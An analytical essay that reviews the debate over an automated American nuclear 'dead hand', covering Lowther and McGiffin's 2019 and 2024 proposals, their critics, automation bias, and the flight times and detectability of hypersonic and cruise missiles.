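Reiner and Wehsener went through the parts of the NC3 system to try to work out what AI should help with. Both worked at Technology for Global Security, a think tank in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Reiner had earlier served in the Pentagon and on the National Security Council staff. They were tired of a debate conducted in "Terminator GIFs and exasperated tweets", but they also found the call for an "automated strategic response system" too vague to be useful. They argued that some forms of AI had been part of American and Russian warning systems since the Cold War, so the sensible question was where to add more, how much, and at what risk.

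They suspected that the article reflected an intense debate inside the US government. An article by two people writing in their own names is weak evidence of that. Their better evidence is a remark by General John Hyten, a former head of Strategic Command, that AI could "play an important part" in modernizing NC3. This shows official interest in AI, but not in automated launch.

Published estimates of the number of subsystems in American NC3 range from 107 to 240. Reiner and Wehsener identified about 99 using only open sources. After interviewing specialists in AI and in NC3, they judged about 39 percent of the 99, or roughly 39 systems, to be plausible candidates for deep learning, a method in which software with many layers of simple units learns patterns from large amounts of data. Extrapolating to the whole of NC3, they wrote that "93-plus" systems could use deep learning.

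They do not show the calculation, but the figure matches 39 percent of the highest estimate:

- 0.39 × 240 = 93.6
- 0.39 × 107 = 41.7

The lowest estimate therefore gives a total of about 42, less than half as many. "93-plus" is close to the top of the range their own numbers allow, though it sounds like a minimum.

Both totals also depend on the unidentified systems resembling the identified ones, and there is little reason to expect this, because secrecy is one reason for the gaps. If there are only 107 subsystems, this hardly matters, because only eight would be missing and the true number of candidates would lie between 39 and 47. If there are 240, then 141 are missing and the number could be anywhere from 39 to 180. Counts of NC3 subsystems also usually leave out space systems, which Reiner and Wehsener regard as prime candidates, and this could make both totals too low.

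Reiner and Wehsener's examples are a radio receiver terminal, equipment in submarine radio rooms and a satellite communications service, where deep learning might help to process signals or carry voice and data. None of these would decide on a launch. Reiner and Wehsener say that all the candidates together would not amount to the automated response system that Lowther and McGiffin described. No designer they spoke to had said they intended to put deep learning into these systems, but Reiner and Wehsener expected some of it to happen anyway, because defense contractors tend to build in whatever technology they can sell.

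Reiner and Wehsener worried about how errors might add up. If ten systems pass information along a chain, each is right 99 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the whole chain is right only about 90 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904). This is only an illustration, since the real network has backups, but backups help less if they share a flaw. Reiner and Wehsener also ask what deep learning would mean for dual phenomenology, the rule that satellites and radars should confirm an attack independently. If similar software interpreted both sets of data, the same weakness might cause errors in both. They leave open whether engineers could test for such problems before putting the system into service, and want more AI specialists from outside government to work on the question. Their own organization's business was bringing such specialists together with policymakers, but the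 question is still a good one.

### Which uses of automation make war less likely

Horowitz, whom Field had interviewed, published a longer analysis with two defense specialists in December 2019. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argue that the effect of automation depends on the task. Automation improves safety in predictable tasks, as it has in airliners, but can fail badly in conditions its designers did not foresee. They also distinguish machine learning from older software, which follows rules that people wrote and which nuclear forces have used for decades. They considered machine learning too immature to run nuclear operations without human control, partly because an enemy can fool it with false data or corrupt the data it learns from.

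The main uses they consider have something to be said on both sides:

| Use of automation | How it might help | How it might do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting warning data | Operators recognize threats and false alarms sooner | Operators trust a confident alert that is wrong |
| Sending orders | Orders get through damaged or jammed links | Fewer steps remain at which someone could stop a mistake |
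| Predicting an enemy's first strike | Leaders gain reassurance that no attack is coming | Biased data confirms what leaders already fear |
| Flying nuclear bombers without crews | Aircraft stay up longer and are harder to destroy on the ground | An enemy hacks the aircraft, or its owner loses control of it |
| Automatic retaliation | An enemy may expect certain punishment | An accident can lead straight to a launch |

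They are most hopeful about communications and defense. Long-endurance drones could relay messages if an enemy destroyed American satellites, and networks might repair themselves after an attack. Such measures would make it harder to cut a president off from the forces, which was also the purpose of O'Brien's command posts and links.

Horowitz and colleagues also see a way for automation to give the president more time. If software cuts two minutes from assessing a warning and sending an order, the president can spend those two minutes thinking. This is a real alternative to the 2019 proposal because it speeds up detecting and directing but leaves deciding to a person. But Lowther and McGiffin had already pointed out that such help gains little against a missile that arrives within six minutes. The alternative's value therefore depends on how many attacks would come that fast.

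Even a system that only gives advice can do harm. In the Cold War, the KGB developed VRYAN, a computer program that compared Soviet and American strength. It was supposed to help Soviet leaders judge when they would have to strike first to keep the United States from gaining decisive superiority. Intelligence officers tended to submit reports that fitted what the leaders already believed, and the program's results then reinforced those beliefs. In 1983, Moscow allegedly raised the readiness of some forces during the NATO exercise Able Archer, out of fear that the exercise was cover for an attack. Soviet leaders were already suspicious, so it is hard to say how much VRYAN contributed, but it may have brought war closer even though it could not launch weapons.

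Horowitz and colleagues expect countries to take more risks with automation when they doubt that their nuclear forces would survive an attack. A country sure of its second strike could miss a warning and still retaliate, so it gains little from speed. They place the United States among the secure countries and expect it to keep its existing arrangements. The theory also fits Lowther and McGiffin, who wanted automation because they thought the balance was "shifting away from the United States". On this account, the two sides disagree less about AI than about how well American forces and command links would survive an attack.

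### Whether support would stay support

Johnson is less comfortable with the idea of AI as an aid. He accepts that nuclear-armed states broadly agree not to let machines make launch decisions, and he thinks commanders unlikely to hand over that authority knowingly. His worry is that they might do so without noticing. It goes roughly like this:

1. Armed forces adopt AI to collect information, predict an enemy's moves and suggest plans.
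2. The software performs as well as people, or better, in war games and exercises.
3. Planners come to regard its conclusions as equal or superior to their own, even when they cannot follow the reasoning.
4. They check less, and the recommendation becomes the decision in all but name.

Johnson draws on psychology for the last two steps. People come to trust a machine that has been reliable, sometimes despite evidence that it is wrong. They may treat it as a teammate or an authority to obey. People also tend to try less hard when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing, and Johnson reports similar effects when the partner is a machine. In a shorter version for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he warns that a human in the loop is "not a panacea", a phrase Horowitz and colleagues also use.

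This is a serious objection to everyone who wants to confine AI to a supporting role, including Lowther and McGiffin in their more cautious passages. But the evidence is indirect, because the experiments Johnson relies on did not involve a president or a nuclear commander. Such a person might trust a machine less when the stakes are so high, or rely on it more with only minutes to decide. Johnson also notes that people trained about automation bias were less likely to make certain errors, which suggests that an AI in a supporting role would not inevitably end up in control.

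Johnson is inconsistent about how bad it would be. His abstract says AI decision support "will be fundamentally destabilizing", but the body of the article calls such tools "not necessarily destabilizing" and a "double-edged sword", and allows that better information might give commanders more time. The milder claim is easier to defend. He suggests, as one remedy, that the great powers agree not to use AI to authorize nuclear launches. He doubts that anyone could verify such a ban but thinks it worth exploring as a norm. A ban would stop a system that launches by itself, but not the gradual process that worries him most, in which a person still gives the order.

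Johnson also thinks that authoritarian governments will find automation more tempting than democracies will, because a leader who fears a coup may prefer a machine to a large circle of officers. He names China, North Korea and Pakistan, but acknowledges that the evidence does not suggest China has delegated launch authority to anyone lower in the chain of command. Although the 2019 proposal came from a democracy, it does not disprove his claim about governments, because the two people who wrote it were writing for themselves.

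### The proposal and the scholars

Johnson's article, subtitled "Dr. Strangelove Redux?", deals with the same problem as Lowther and McGiffin's, but he does not cite them or any of the magazine pieces that answered them. He uses KAIROS, the DARPA research program, to illustrate how AI might work inside NC3, and describes it as drawing together the events of a nuclear attack. That use of the program is in the War on the Rocks article but not in the DARPA announcement he cites. Horowitz and colleagues use Perimeter as their example when they discuss dead hand systems.

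These two studies discuss the idea rather than the article, but two are too few to show how scholars in general have treated the proposal. The direct replies appeared in magazines and on news sites within three months. No writer or interviewee in them defended letting a machine make the launch decision. The most sympathetic were Reiner and Wehsener, who agreed that gaps in American NC3 deserved serious attention but saw no need for a dead hand to close them.

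## How the authors answered, and the system they described in 2024

Lowther replied to the critics in the same magazine seven weeks after the article appeared, under his name alone. In *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, Lowther (2019) explained that he and McGiffin had picked a provocative title because too few people pay attention to NC3. He called the argument itself "far more nuanced" and complained that critics had turned it into a straw man and condemned it as heresy.

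The complaint is partly right, because AI was one of four options in the article and a reader of Motherboard's report would hardly have known it. But O'Brien had said only that the two men wanted the country to "consider" such a system, and they had themselves described a machine that detects an attack, selects the response and orders it. Lowther does not retract that description or add a person who would have to confirm the launch. He repeats that time pressure could turn "detect, decide, direct" into "decide, detect, direct", with AI playing a part. He thinks the Russian and Chinese governments have no moral qualms about this, and he expects that competition with them may push the United States into technologies its leaders now rule out. If that forecast came true, it would not make the system any safer.

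Lowther also objects that skeptics want AI to be perfect before it replaces people, even though people make mistakes under stress, fall into groupthink and have biases. He thinks the United States has avoided nuclear miscalculation through layers of security, and that an AI system would need layers too. He is right that perfection is the wrong test. But several of the existing layers are people, such as the officers on the conference calls and the president, and the 2019 design would have bypassed them during an attack. Lowther needed to explain what would replace them, but had not done so in October 2019.

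Teaching NC3 courses had left Lowther and McGiffin worried that the present system might fail before a president could respond, even after modernization. Lowther cites a study by David Deptula, William LaPlante and Robert Haddick, who found that NC3 had suffered from "benign neglect" and needed large-scale modernization. The study supports only part of Lowther and McGiffin's case, which also requires that modernization will not be enough. Lowther admits that AI has limitations but doubts that they will last. He points out that the United States landed on the Moon less than seven years after President Kennedy's challenge, which fits Kennedy's speech of September 1962. NASA, however, could fly test missions before attempting a landing.

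### Why they thought the need had grown

The two men returned to the subject in War on the Rocks on March 28, 2024. By then Lowther was vice president for research at the National Institute for Deterrence Studies, and McGiffin was its vice president for education. They wrote that America now needed a dead hand "more than ever", and gave these reasons:

- China had begun an unprecedented expansion of its nuclear arsenal.
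- Russia had invaded Ukraine, made repeated nuclear threats and suspended its participation in New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces that has since expired.
- North Korea had started a massive expansion of its own arsenal.
- The United States had not added a single weapon or fielded a new delivery vehicle.

These are mostly reasons to worry about the size of arsenals, and firing more missiles does not make them arrive sooner. Lowther and McGiffin say that the number of new enemy capabilities adds to attack-time compression, but they do not explain how. Perhaps they mean that a larger first strike could destroy more American missiles and command posts, which would make waiting more dangerous. That would be a reasonable argument, although they again leave out the American submarines at sea. They also claim that the combined Russian, Chinese and North Korean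 arsenals dwarf those of the democracies, but they give no warhead counts.

Their other new argument is that the military regularly rehearses a nuclear attack, but the president does not take part. A president might therefore have to choose a response within ten minutes, while moving to a bunker or an aircraft, without ever having practiced. Lowther and McGiffin call this "on-the-job training at its worst". The argument is strong, and it does not depend on AI, since a president could start attending exercises under the present system, as they also recommend.

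### A decision in peacetime and two modes

The process described in the 2024 War on the Rocks article begins in peacetime after the election, when the president meets with advisers to go through a comprehensive set of scenarios for an enemy first strike. The president picks a preferred response to each scenario, and the choices go into the system. In 2019 Lowther and McGiffin had said only that the president would decide ahead of time.

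The system has two modes. In manual mode, it processes warning data faster than the present system does and shows the president the option closest to what he or she chose in peacetime, but the president still decides. Lowther and McGiffin say this is not a dead hand, and that it is valuable because it protects the president from the bad decisions people make under stress. In automatic mode, the system detects incoming weapons, matches the attack to the closest pre-selected response and authorizes that response.

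The president controls the switch. In a nuclear crisis, for example, he or she could set the system to automatic and tell the adversary that the system will respond to any strike on the United States. Lowther and McGiffin hope the announcement would restrain the adversary and help calm the crisis.

A hypothetical attack shows how the two modes differ. Suppose the president decides in advance that if an enemy fires two hundred missiles at the American silos, the United States will strike the enemy's remaining missile bases. Two years later, in a crisis, an enemy launches two hundred missiles at the American silos.

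1. Satellites pick up the heat of the rockets. Several algorithms examine the data separately, and all of them classify it as a missile launch.
2. Radars detect the missiles in flight, which confirms the warning.
3. The system compares the attack with the stored scenarios and finds the strike on the silos.
4. In manual mode, officers set up a conference with the president, who sees the planned strike on the missile bases as the recommended option. The president can accept it, choose something else or wait.
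5. In automatic mode, the system authorizes the strike on the missile bases, and the order goes out to the forces.

Manual mode might save a minute or two in assessing the data and finding the right plan. Automatic mode also saves the time needed to reach the president and get an answer, which is the larger gain if a missile is six minutes away. But the president may be alive, on the telephone and know something that isn't in the software's data, perhaps that the attacker's government has just fallen or that its leader is calling to say the launch was a mistake. Lowther and McGiffin do not say whether the president could cancel the order, or how long he or she would have to do it.

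If the president switches the system to automatic only in a crisis, the dead hand will be off during a surprise attack in peacetime. The president would then have to decide within minutes, as now, though with somewhat better help. Leaving the system on automatic all the time would avoid this, but Lowther and McGiffin do not propose that. Their design therefore helps least against a surprise attack, which was a large part of their worry in 2019.

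### What "closest" leaves open

No set of scenarios can include every attack. Suppose the same president has prepared for one other case, a single nuclear missile fired at an American base in the Pacific, and has chosen to respond with one nuclear weapon against a similar base. A submarine then fires two missiles at the early-warning radar in Alaska, and nothing else happens.

If the software compares the number of weapons, two missiles are much closer to one than to two hundred, and the system orders a single nuclear strike. If it gives more weight to the purpose of the attack, it may treat the loss of a radar as the start of a large strike on the American homeland and order the attack on all the enemy's missile bases. Both are defensible readings of "closest". The president approved both responses, but someone else set the weight of each feature of an attack, and those weights determine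 which response the country carries out. Lowther and McGiffin do not say who would set them or whether the president would see them.

Lowther and McGiffin also set no limit on how poor a match can be. One scenario on a list is always the closest, so without a limit the system would find a response to every attack it detected, including one that the president would have chosen not to answer with nuclear weapons. The president could store "wait" as the response to some scenarios, or to anything unfamiliar, but Lowther and McGiffin do not mention this option, and their announced threat to respond automatically to "any strike" suggests they did not intend it. It is also unclear whether "any strike" includes non-nuclear strikes. It might, since Lowther had warned in his 2019 reply that conventional cruise missiles might endanger the command system.

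A human adviser would also struggle with the attack on the radar, but could tell the president that none of the plans fits. The president could then ask for a new one or wait to see whether more missiles follow. Manual mode still allows this, as long as the president does not simply accept the recommendation on the screen.

### Algorithms that must agree

In 2024, Lowther and McGiffin also describe the layers of safeguards that the 2019 reply had called for. For each task the system gives to AI, several algorithms of different design would have to agree before the result passed to the next stage. If they disagreed, a person would have to step in. Lowther and McGiffin compare this with the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model of accident prevention, in which each safeguard has holes but an error gets through only where the holes line up. They see the same principle in the rule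 that satellites and radars must both confirm a launch.

How well this would prevent false alarms depends on whether the algorithms make different mistakes. Requiring unanimity also makes the system less likely to act on its own when an attack is real. For example, using invented figures, if three algorithms each recognize 95 percent of real attacks and their errors are independent, all three will recognize only about 86 percent of them (0.95³ ≈ 0.857). In about one real attack in seven, the system would stop and wait for a person.

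Disagreement between the algorithms matters most in automatic mode, because if the president is dead, somebody else has to settle it. That person could be an officer at a console with a few minutes and very little information, much like the officers in Perimeter's bunker. Lowther and McGiffin do not say who it would be or what authority that person would have. They say that an American dead hand would serve a purpose similar to Perimeter's, which they describe as giving Soviet leaders confidence that retaliation would follow even if they died. Their account of Perimeter also leaves out the officers and describes a system that goes from lost contact to launch.

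Another of their reasons for trusting the design is that the present system collects a great deal of data, which engineers could use to train algorithms for narrow tasks such as recognizing the heat of a rocket. This partly answers the problem they raised in 2019, that nuclear war offers no repeated practice, because rocket launches are much more common than nuclear attacks. However, the data would not train software to infer what the launching country intends.

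The other argument is that the United States has had about three dozen accidents with nuclear weapons since 1950, none of which caused a nuclear explosion, because the weapons had redundant safety features. Those features had to prevent an explosion, but a dead hand must also launch weapons when nobody is there to order it, and a safeguard that blocks a mistaken launch may block an intended one. Lowther and McGiffin's examples of dead man's switches show the difference. The switch on an early electric streetcar was "fail-safe", but they call the one on early B-52 bombers "fail-fatal" because it would set off the nuclear bombs if the crew was incapacitated and the aircraft fell below a set altitude.

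### The naval model behind the design

Lowther and McGiffin name the Rational Behavior Model as a technical template. Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School developed it to organize the software of unmanned vehicles. *The Rational Behavior Model* (1993) divides the software into strategic, tactical and execution levels, which separates mission planning at the top from the code that operates the vehicle. *The Rational Behavior Software Architecture for Intelligent Ships* (1996) extended the idea from underwater vehicles to surface ships.

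In *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology*, Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2017) explain how the top level works. A person writes the mission as a flow diagram. At each step the vehicle, or a human taking its place, carries out a task and reports success, failure or constraint, which determines the next step. "Constraint" can mean that time has run out, that continuing would be unethical, or that nobody can tell whether the task has succeeded. The software can then move to a step for handling exceptions. Because the diagram is finite, the operator can test every path through it before the mission starts.

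This is a sensible model for a system in which a president decides in advance, because it keeps machine learning away from the top-level choices and a president could in principle read the whole plan. Brutzman and colleagues also want one person to be legally responsible for the mission, and write that "algorithms cannot replace human responsibility". Lowther and McGiffin do not use this argument, though it would partly answer O'Brien's objection about accountability.

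The model is a poor fit for a system that matches an attack to the "closest" scenario. A diagram of this kind could include the missiles fired at the Alaskan radar as a constraint, and the exception step could be to ask a person or to wait. Lowther and McGiffin's system instead looks for the nearest stored answer. They could add an exception for poor matches, but automatic mode would then depend on a person in the cases nobody had foreseen. Testing every path in the diagram also would not show how the sensors, networks and people would behave in a war. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that no current simulation can capture the whole of nuclear command during a real crisis.

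### The two versions side by side

The 2024 proposal is clearer than the 2019 one, and in several respects more cautious:

| Point | August 2019 | March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing responses | The president decides ahead of time | The president decides at a peacetime conference, scenario by scenario |
| Matching the attack | AI picks the appropriate approved option | The system finds the closest pre-selected option |
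| The president's role during an attack | None in the main description | Decides in manual mode; none described in automatic mode |
| When it can act alone | Not stated | After the president switches it to automatic, for example in a crisis |
| Safeguard against errors | Not described | Different algorithms must agree, or a person steps in |
| Technical example | KAIROS, which would learn patterns of events from data | The Rational Behavior Model, which follows a plan written beforehand |
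| General AI | Harder to design than narrow AI | Opposed |
| Relation to Perimeter | Would go far beyond it | Would serve a similar purpose |
| Other solutions | Second strike, pre-emption, equal danger for the adversary | Not compared, though AI is still only "one way" to address the problem |

Manual mode is the main concession. It expands the 2019 article's passage about assisting humans, which the first critics had mostly ignored, into half of the design. Automatic mode keeps the bolder part of the article's proposal, with a switch that the president controls.

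### Whether AI would have decision-making authority

Lowther and McGiffin say that their system "avoids giving artificial intelligence decision-making authority". This is clearly true in manual mode. They could argue that it is also true in automatic mode, because the president made the decision at the peacetime conference and the system only carries it out once the conditions are met. AI would help interpret the sensor data, and fixed rules would handle everything else.

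But the president's decision was conditional, in the form "if this kind of attack happens, respond in this way". During an attack, somebody or something has to determine whether the condition is true, and in automatic mode the system does that. It also chooses among the stored responses and can, in Lowther and McGiffin's words, "authorize the execution of a response". They quote a Pentagon handbook that lists decision-making as a function of NC3, separate from monitoring the situation and directing the forces. In automatic mode, the system would perform all three.

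Their claim is also doubtful because they do not say whether AI would perform the matching step. If AI performs it, AI chooses the response. If fixed rules perform it, the claim is narrowly true, but the requirement that several algorithms agree may not apply, because they describe it only for tasks that use AI. Fixed rules would make the choice more predictable, but no person would make it, and O'Brien objected to that regardless of the type of software.

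It would be fairer to say that the president delegates the decision in advance and can withdraw the delegation until an attack begins. This does differ from a machine that sets its own aims, which Lowther and McGiffin accuse their critics of imagining. They complain of "emotional arguments" about a general AI that will kill everyone, and say that a system with narrow functions cannot turn into Skynet. O'Brien had mentioned Skynet in his title, but his main objections were about bad data and responsibility.

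Lowther and McGiffin treat Reiner and Wehsener more kindly, quoting their appeal for a debate about technical advantages and drawbacks. In the same sentence, Reiner and Wehsener criticize vague calls for an "automated strategic response system". Lowther and McGiffin do not mention that this was their own phrase from 2019.

### Since 2024

The second article seems to have drawn no direct reply comparable to O'Brien's. Writers on nuclear automation still cite the proposal, though mostly as an example. In War on the Rocks in August 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz mention it alongside the Soviet Dead Hand, which they regard as fundamentally defensive. They are concerned instead that a country might use automated nuclear threats to protect a conquest, for instance if Russia invaded Estonia and wanted to keep NATO out.

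Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College, discusses the general idea of an AI dead hand in the journal *Survival*. According to RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*, a Russian-language news report on his article, he grants that such a system has the advantage of certainty, because it would retaliate even if part of the command system failed. He objects that deterrence also needs time, communication and the ability to reassess a situation, all of which depend on people. Under the 2024 design, a president who relies on the choices made in peacetime cannot reassess them once the system has acted, and retaliation is not certain because the system stops whenever its algorithms disagree.

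Neither Lowther nor McGiffin appears to have published a further version of the proposal in 2025 or 2026, though a remark in a talk or interview could easily have escaped notice. Lowther hosts the podcast NucleCast. In the episode *AI Development in Defense and Nuclear Deterrence*, he spoke with Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security about the benefits and risks of military AI, including its use in nuclear command. In another episode, *Artificial Intelligence at the Nuclear Threshold*, the security expert Tom Summers considered whether AI reinforces human decisions or risks replacing them. The published notes for the two episodes give no new position of Lowther's own.

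## Do hypersonic and cruise missiles take away the time to decide?

Lowther and McGiffin use "attack-time compression" for three different problems. A weapon may take only a few minutes to arrive. Sensors may detect it late or not at all. And the attack may cut communications, so that an order never reaches the surviving forces. These problems do not always occur together. A ballistic missile from Russia is in the air for about half an hour, but satellites detect it soon after launch. A slow cruise missile may fly for hours undetected.

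### How long the weapons fly

The six-minute figure in the 2019 article assumes a hypersonic cruise missile fired from fairly close by. Mach 5 at the altitude where these missiles fly is about 1.5 kilometers per second, so in six minutes one of them covers:

- 1.5 km/s × 360 s = 540 km

In practice, a hypersonic cruise missile covers less distance than its top speed suggests, because a rocket first has to bring it up to speed. Wright and Tracy (2024), in *Hypersonic Cruise Missiles*, report that the X-51A, an experimental American vehicle, flew 630 kilometers in about nine minutes in a 2013 test. Better engines would not help much, because missiles that burn jet fuel produce little useful thrust above Mach 7 or 8. Even at Mach 8, a missile travels only about 850 kilometers in six minutes. Washington is roughly 170 kilometers from the open Atlantic, so a ship, submarine or aircraft would have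 to launch within a few hundred kilometers of the coast to hit the city in six minutes.

Russia now has a missile, Zircon, that could take away the time to decide. It reportedly has a range of about 400 kilometers at Mach 5 to 6, and submarines, surface ships and ground launchers can all fire it. From a submarine 200 kilometers offshore, it would reach Washington in roughly four minutes, compared with the 15 or so usually quoted for a submarine-launched ballistic missile.

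Most of that saving comes from the short distance. Wright and Tracy calculate that a hypersonic cruise missile takes longer to cover the same range than a glider or a ballistic missile with a maneuverable warhead. A Zircon fired from a submarine that close would therefore arrive no sooner than a short-range ballistic missile. It would arrive much sooner than an ordinary cruise missile, which needs about 25 minutes at 900 kilometers per hour. Whether a Russian submarine could reach that position unnoticed depends on how well the US Navy tracks submarines, which is secret.

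Hypersonic glide vehicles can reach the United States from Russia itself, but they save little time over missiles that Russia has had for decades. *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles* (Tracy and Wright, 2021) compares a glider based on the HTV-2, an American test vehicle, with a ballistic warhead of the same weight on the same rocket. On the usual path, which needs the least energy, the ballistic warhead climbs more than 1,000 kilometers. On a lower, "depressed" trajectory, it arrives sooner. The glider also takes a low, short path, but the air slows it down all the way. In the model, it takes about 25 minutes to fly from western Russia to the eastern United States, slightly more than a ballistic warhead on a depressed trajectory and slightly less than one on the usual path.

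O'Brien had argued that Avangard, the Russian glider, is slower than a traditional intercontinental missile on a long flight and therefore gives leaders more warning. On the 25-minute route, that is true only in comparison with a depressed trajectory. On a longer route he may be right about both. Tracy and Wright give total flight times for ranges up to about 8,500 kilometers, and their figures allow a rough estimate for 10,000:

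1. The rocket flight and the turn into the glide cover 3,100 kilometers in 10.1 minutes. That leaves 6,900 kilometers to glide.
2. The glider starts this part at 6.1 km/s. Its lift is 2.6 times its drag, so it slows at a rate of (g ÷ 2.6) × (1 − v²/u²), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, v is the glider's speed and u is orbital speed, about 7.9 km/s.
3. Over 6,900 kilometers it slows to a little over 2 km/s, which takes about 26 minutes.
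4. The whole flight therefore lasts about 36 minutes.

A ballistic missile on the usual path needs about 33 minutes for the same distance. The difference is too small to rely on, because Avangard may start faster or glide better than the HTV-2. Outsiders have little data to check this against. Avangard flew just over 6,000 kilometers in a December 2018 test, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank. That is less than the distance to the American East Coast. Still, a glider would have to be very different from the one in the model to get from Russia to the United States in half the time of a ballistic missile.

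In 2019 General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, gave the Senate roughly the impression that hypersonic missiles shorten the time to decide. He said that a ballistic missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive and that a hypersonic weapon could take half as long, "depending on where it is launched from". Tracy and Wright object that the launch point accounts for the whole difference, since a ballistic missile fired from close by would also arrive sooner. They also accuse Pentagon officials of shaping technical claims to win support for new weapons. Their model shows that Hyten's comparison was misleading, but it is not evidence of why he made it, and he did mention the launch point.

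Tracy worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, but two agencies that advise Congress have reached similar conclusions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a glider would not travel faster than a ballistic warhead. The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Hypersonic Weapons and Alternatives* covers American non-nuclear weapons and treats ballistic missiles with maneuverable warheads as a cheaper alternative that is also fast enough.

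### O'Brien's reply, weapon by weapon

Lowther and McGiffin had written that Avangard, the Poseidon underwater drone and two cruise missiles might disable the American command system before it could respond. O'Brien examined each of Russia's new weapons and concluded that none changed the strategic balance.

Avangard flies an unpredictable path, so the president might not know where each warhead would land, but would probably know how many were coming and therefore the scale of the attack. Bombers would have time to take off, and the president could consider moving or even order retaliation.

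**Poseidon** is a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead and enough range to cross an ocean. It threatens ports and coastal cities, but it cannot reach Strategic Command's headquarters at Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska, and O'Brien thinks it is unlikely to get far enough up the Chesapeake Bay to threaten leaders in Washington. It might destroy a submarine base, but not the submarines already at sea. Even at 100 knots, it would need more than a day to cross the Atlantic.

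**Burevestnik** is a nuclear-powered cruise missile whose extreme range would let it approach from directions that American radars do not watch closely. O'Brien doubts that Russia can make it work well, since the United States gave up on a similar weapon. Even if it works, he thinks it would pose much the same detection problem as any other cruise missile.

**Submarine-launched cruise missiles** are the most serious case, and O'Brien admits they are hard to detect and could hit the capital. But he says the problem "has existed for decades". The Soviet Union potentially had dozens of nuclear-powered attack submarines that could have fired such missiles at Washington. The United States responded by dispersing its leaders among several fixed and mobile sites, and later placed interceptors around the city. It also tried JLENS, a system of radars on tethered balloons, which O'Brien calls "ill-fated".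 One balloon broke loose in 2015 and drifted over Pennsylvania.

O'Brien concedes that Washington might always have been vulnerable. The history he describes is evidence against the claim that Russia's new weapons created the problem, but it doesn't show that anyone has solved it. He also relies on Vladimir Putin's statements that the new weapons are meant to get past American missile defenses. That may well be their purpose, but some American analysts point out that Russia could also use Avangard in a first strike against urgent targets.

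Several of the weapons have entered service since the 2019 exchange. The table draws on the Congressional Research Service for the gliders and on Wright and Tracy for Zircon. The entries for Poseidon and Burevestnik rest on Putin's own announcements.

| Weapon | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Avangard (Russia) | Nuclear glider on a long-range missile | Russia announced the first two as active in December 2019 |
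| Zircon (Russia) | Hypersonic cruise missile | In service, and perhaps first used in combat in early 2024 |
| Poseidon (Russia) | Nuclear-powered torpedo | Putin announced a successful test in October 2025 |
| Burevestnik (Russia) | Nuclear-powered cruise missile | Putin announced a successful test in October 2025 |
| DF-17 (China) | Glider on a medium-range missile | In service, with a range of 1,500 to 2,000 km |
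| Glider for the DF-41 (China) | Glider on an intercontinental missile | A US general seemed to confirm that the missile could carry one |
| Orbital glider (China) | Glider that a rocket first puts into orbit | Tested, according to reports |

The two gliders known to be in service, Avangard and the one carried by the DF-17, add little to the danger of a sudden attack on Washington. Each SS-19 rocket used for Avangard reportedly carries one glider, though it could carry six ordinary warheads, and some analysts expect Russia to deploy only a few of the gliders. The DF-17 threatens American bases in Asia but cannot reach the US mainland from China. Zircon matters more because it cuts the flight time of a submarine-launched cruise missile from nearly half an hour to a few minutes. O'Brien's claim that the cruise-missile threat had not grown since the Cold War was therefore easier to defend in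 2019 than it is now.

### What American sensors can see

Gliders are launched on the same kind of large rocket as intercontinental ballistic missiles, so American infrared satellites would almost certainly detect the launch. Following the glider after the rocket burns out is harder. Tracy and Wright calculated that a glider starting its glide at 6 km/s has a surface hotter than 1,300 degrees Celsius, which makes it glow strongly in the infrared. They compared this glow with the faintest source that two generations of US satellites could probably detect.

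The older Defense Support Program satellites could detect the glider for the first 19 minutes of its glide, which covers about three-quarters of its maximum range. The newer Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) could follow it for essentially the whole glide. By the time it became too faint for SBIRS, it would have slowed so much that it could veer at most about 200 kilometers to either side. Its possible targets would then lie within an area about the size of Pennsylvania. That is precise enough to confirm an attack, but not to tell whether the target is Washington or a command bunker nearby.

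Pentagon officials were less confident. In 2020 the under secretary for research and engineering said that hypersonic missiles were at least 20 times dimmer than the targets SBIRS could track, and the head of the Missile Defense Agency asked for new satellites. Tracy and Wright reply that gliders are dim compared with the plume of a big rocket, but still bright enough for the existing sensors. The sensors' true sensitivity is secret, so Tracy and Wright had to estimate it. For the older satellites they relied on the detection of Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and for SBIRS they used a 2004 study of a hypothetical similar system. Recordings of an actual glider test from these satellites would do much to settle the dispute, and the Pentagon presumably has some.

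The United States has started to build the new satellites. In February 2024 it launched two prototypes of the Hypersonic and Ballistic Tracking Space Sensor, designed to follow dim gliders well enough to guide an interceptor. Golden Dome, a planned missile-defense system, is also supposed to track hypersonic weapons and shoot them down. Tracking would help a president even if the interceptors missed. According to the Congressional Research Service, experts disagree about Golden Dome's cost and feasibility.

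Radar, the second half of the American double check, is a weaker point than the satellites, and Lowther and McGiffin could have made a better case about it. A radar can see a ballistic warhead 1,000 kilometers up from more than 3,000 kilometers away. A glider flies at about 50 kilometers or lower, so the curve of the Earth hides it until it is within a few hundred kilometers, or two or three minutes, of the radar. The radars in Alaska, Greenland and England might detect a glider earlier if it passed close to them, but it can steer around them.

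A president who insisted on radar confirmation might therefore get it much later than with a ballistic missile, even though both weapons took the same time to arrive. The president could rely on infrared tracking alone, but would then lose the double check. The designers of an automated system would also have to choose between making it wait for the radars and letting it act on the satellites alone. The unpredictable path would also make it harder for the system to match the attack to a prepared scenario, as it is supposed to do, because a scenario such as "a strike on the silos" depends on knowing the target.

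China's orbital glider would be a more serious challenge to American missile warning. It could approach over the South Pole, while much of the warning system faces north. The Congressional Research Service reports that experts think this could further reduce warning time. The flight would be long, though. The southern route from Beijing to Washington is about 29,000 kilometers, which takes around an hour at orbital speed. If American analysts recognized the launch as an attack, the president would have more time than with an ordinary missile. Warning time could shrink if they mistook it for a space launch or lost track of the weapon before it came down.

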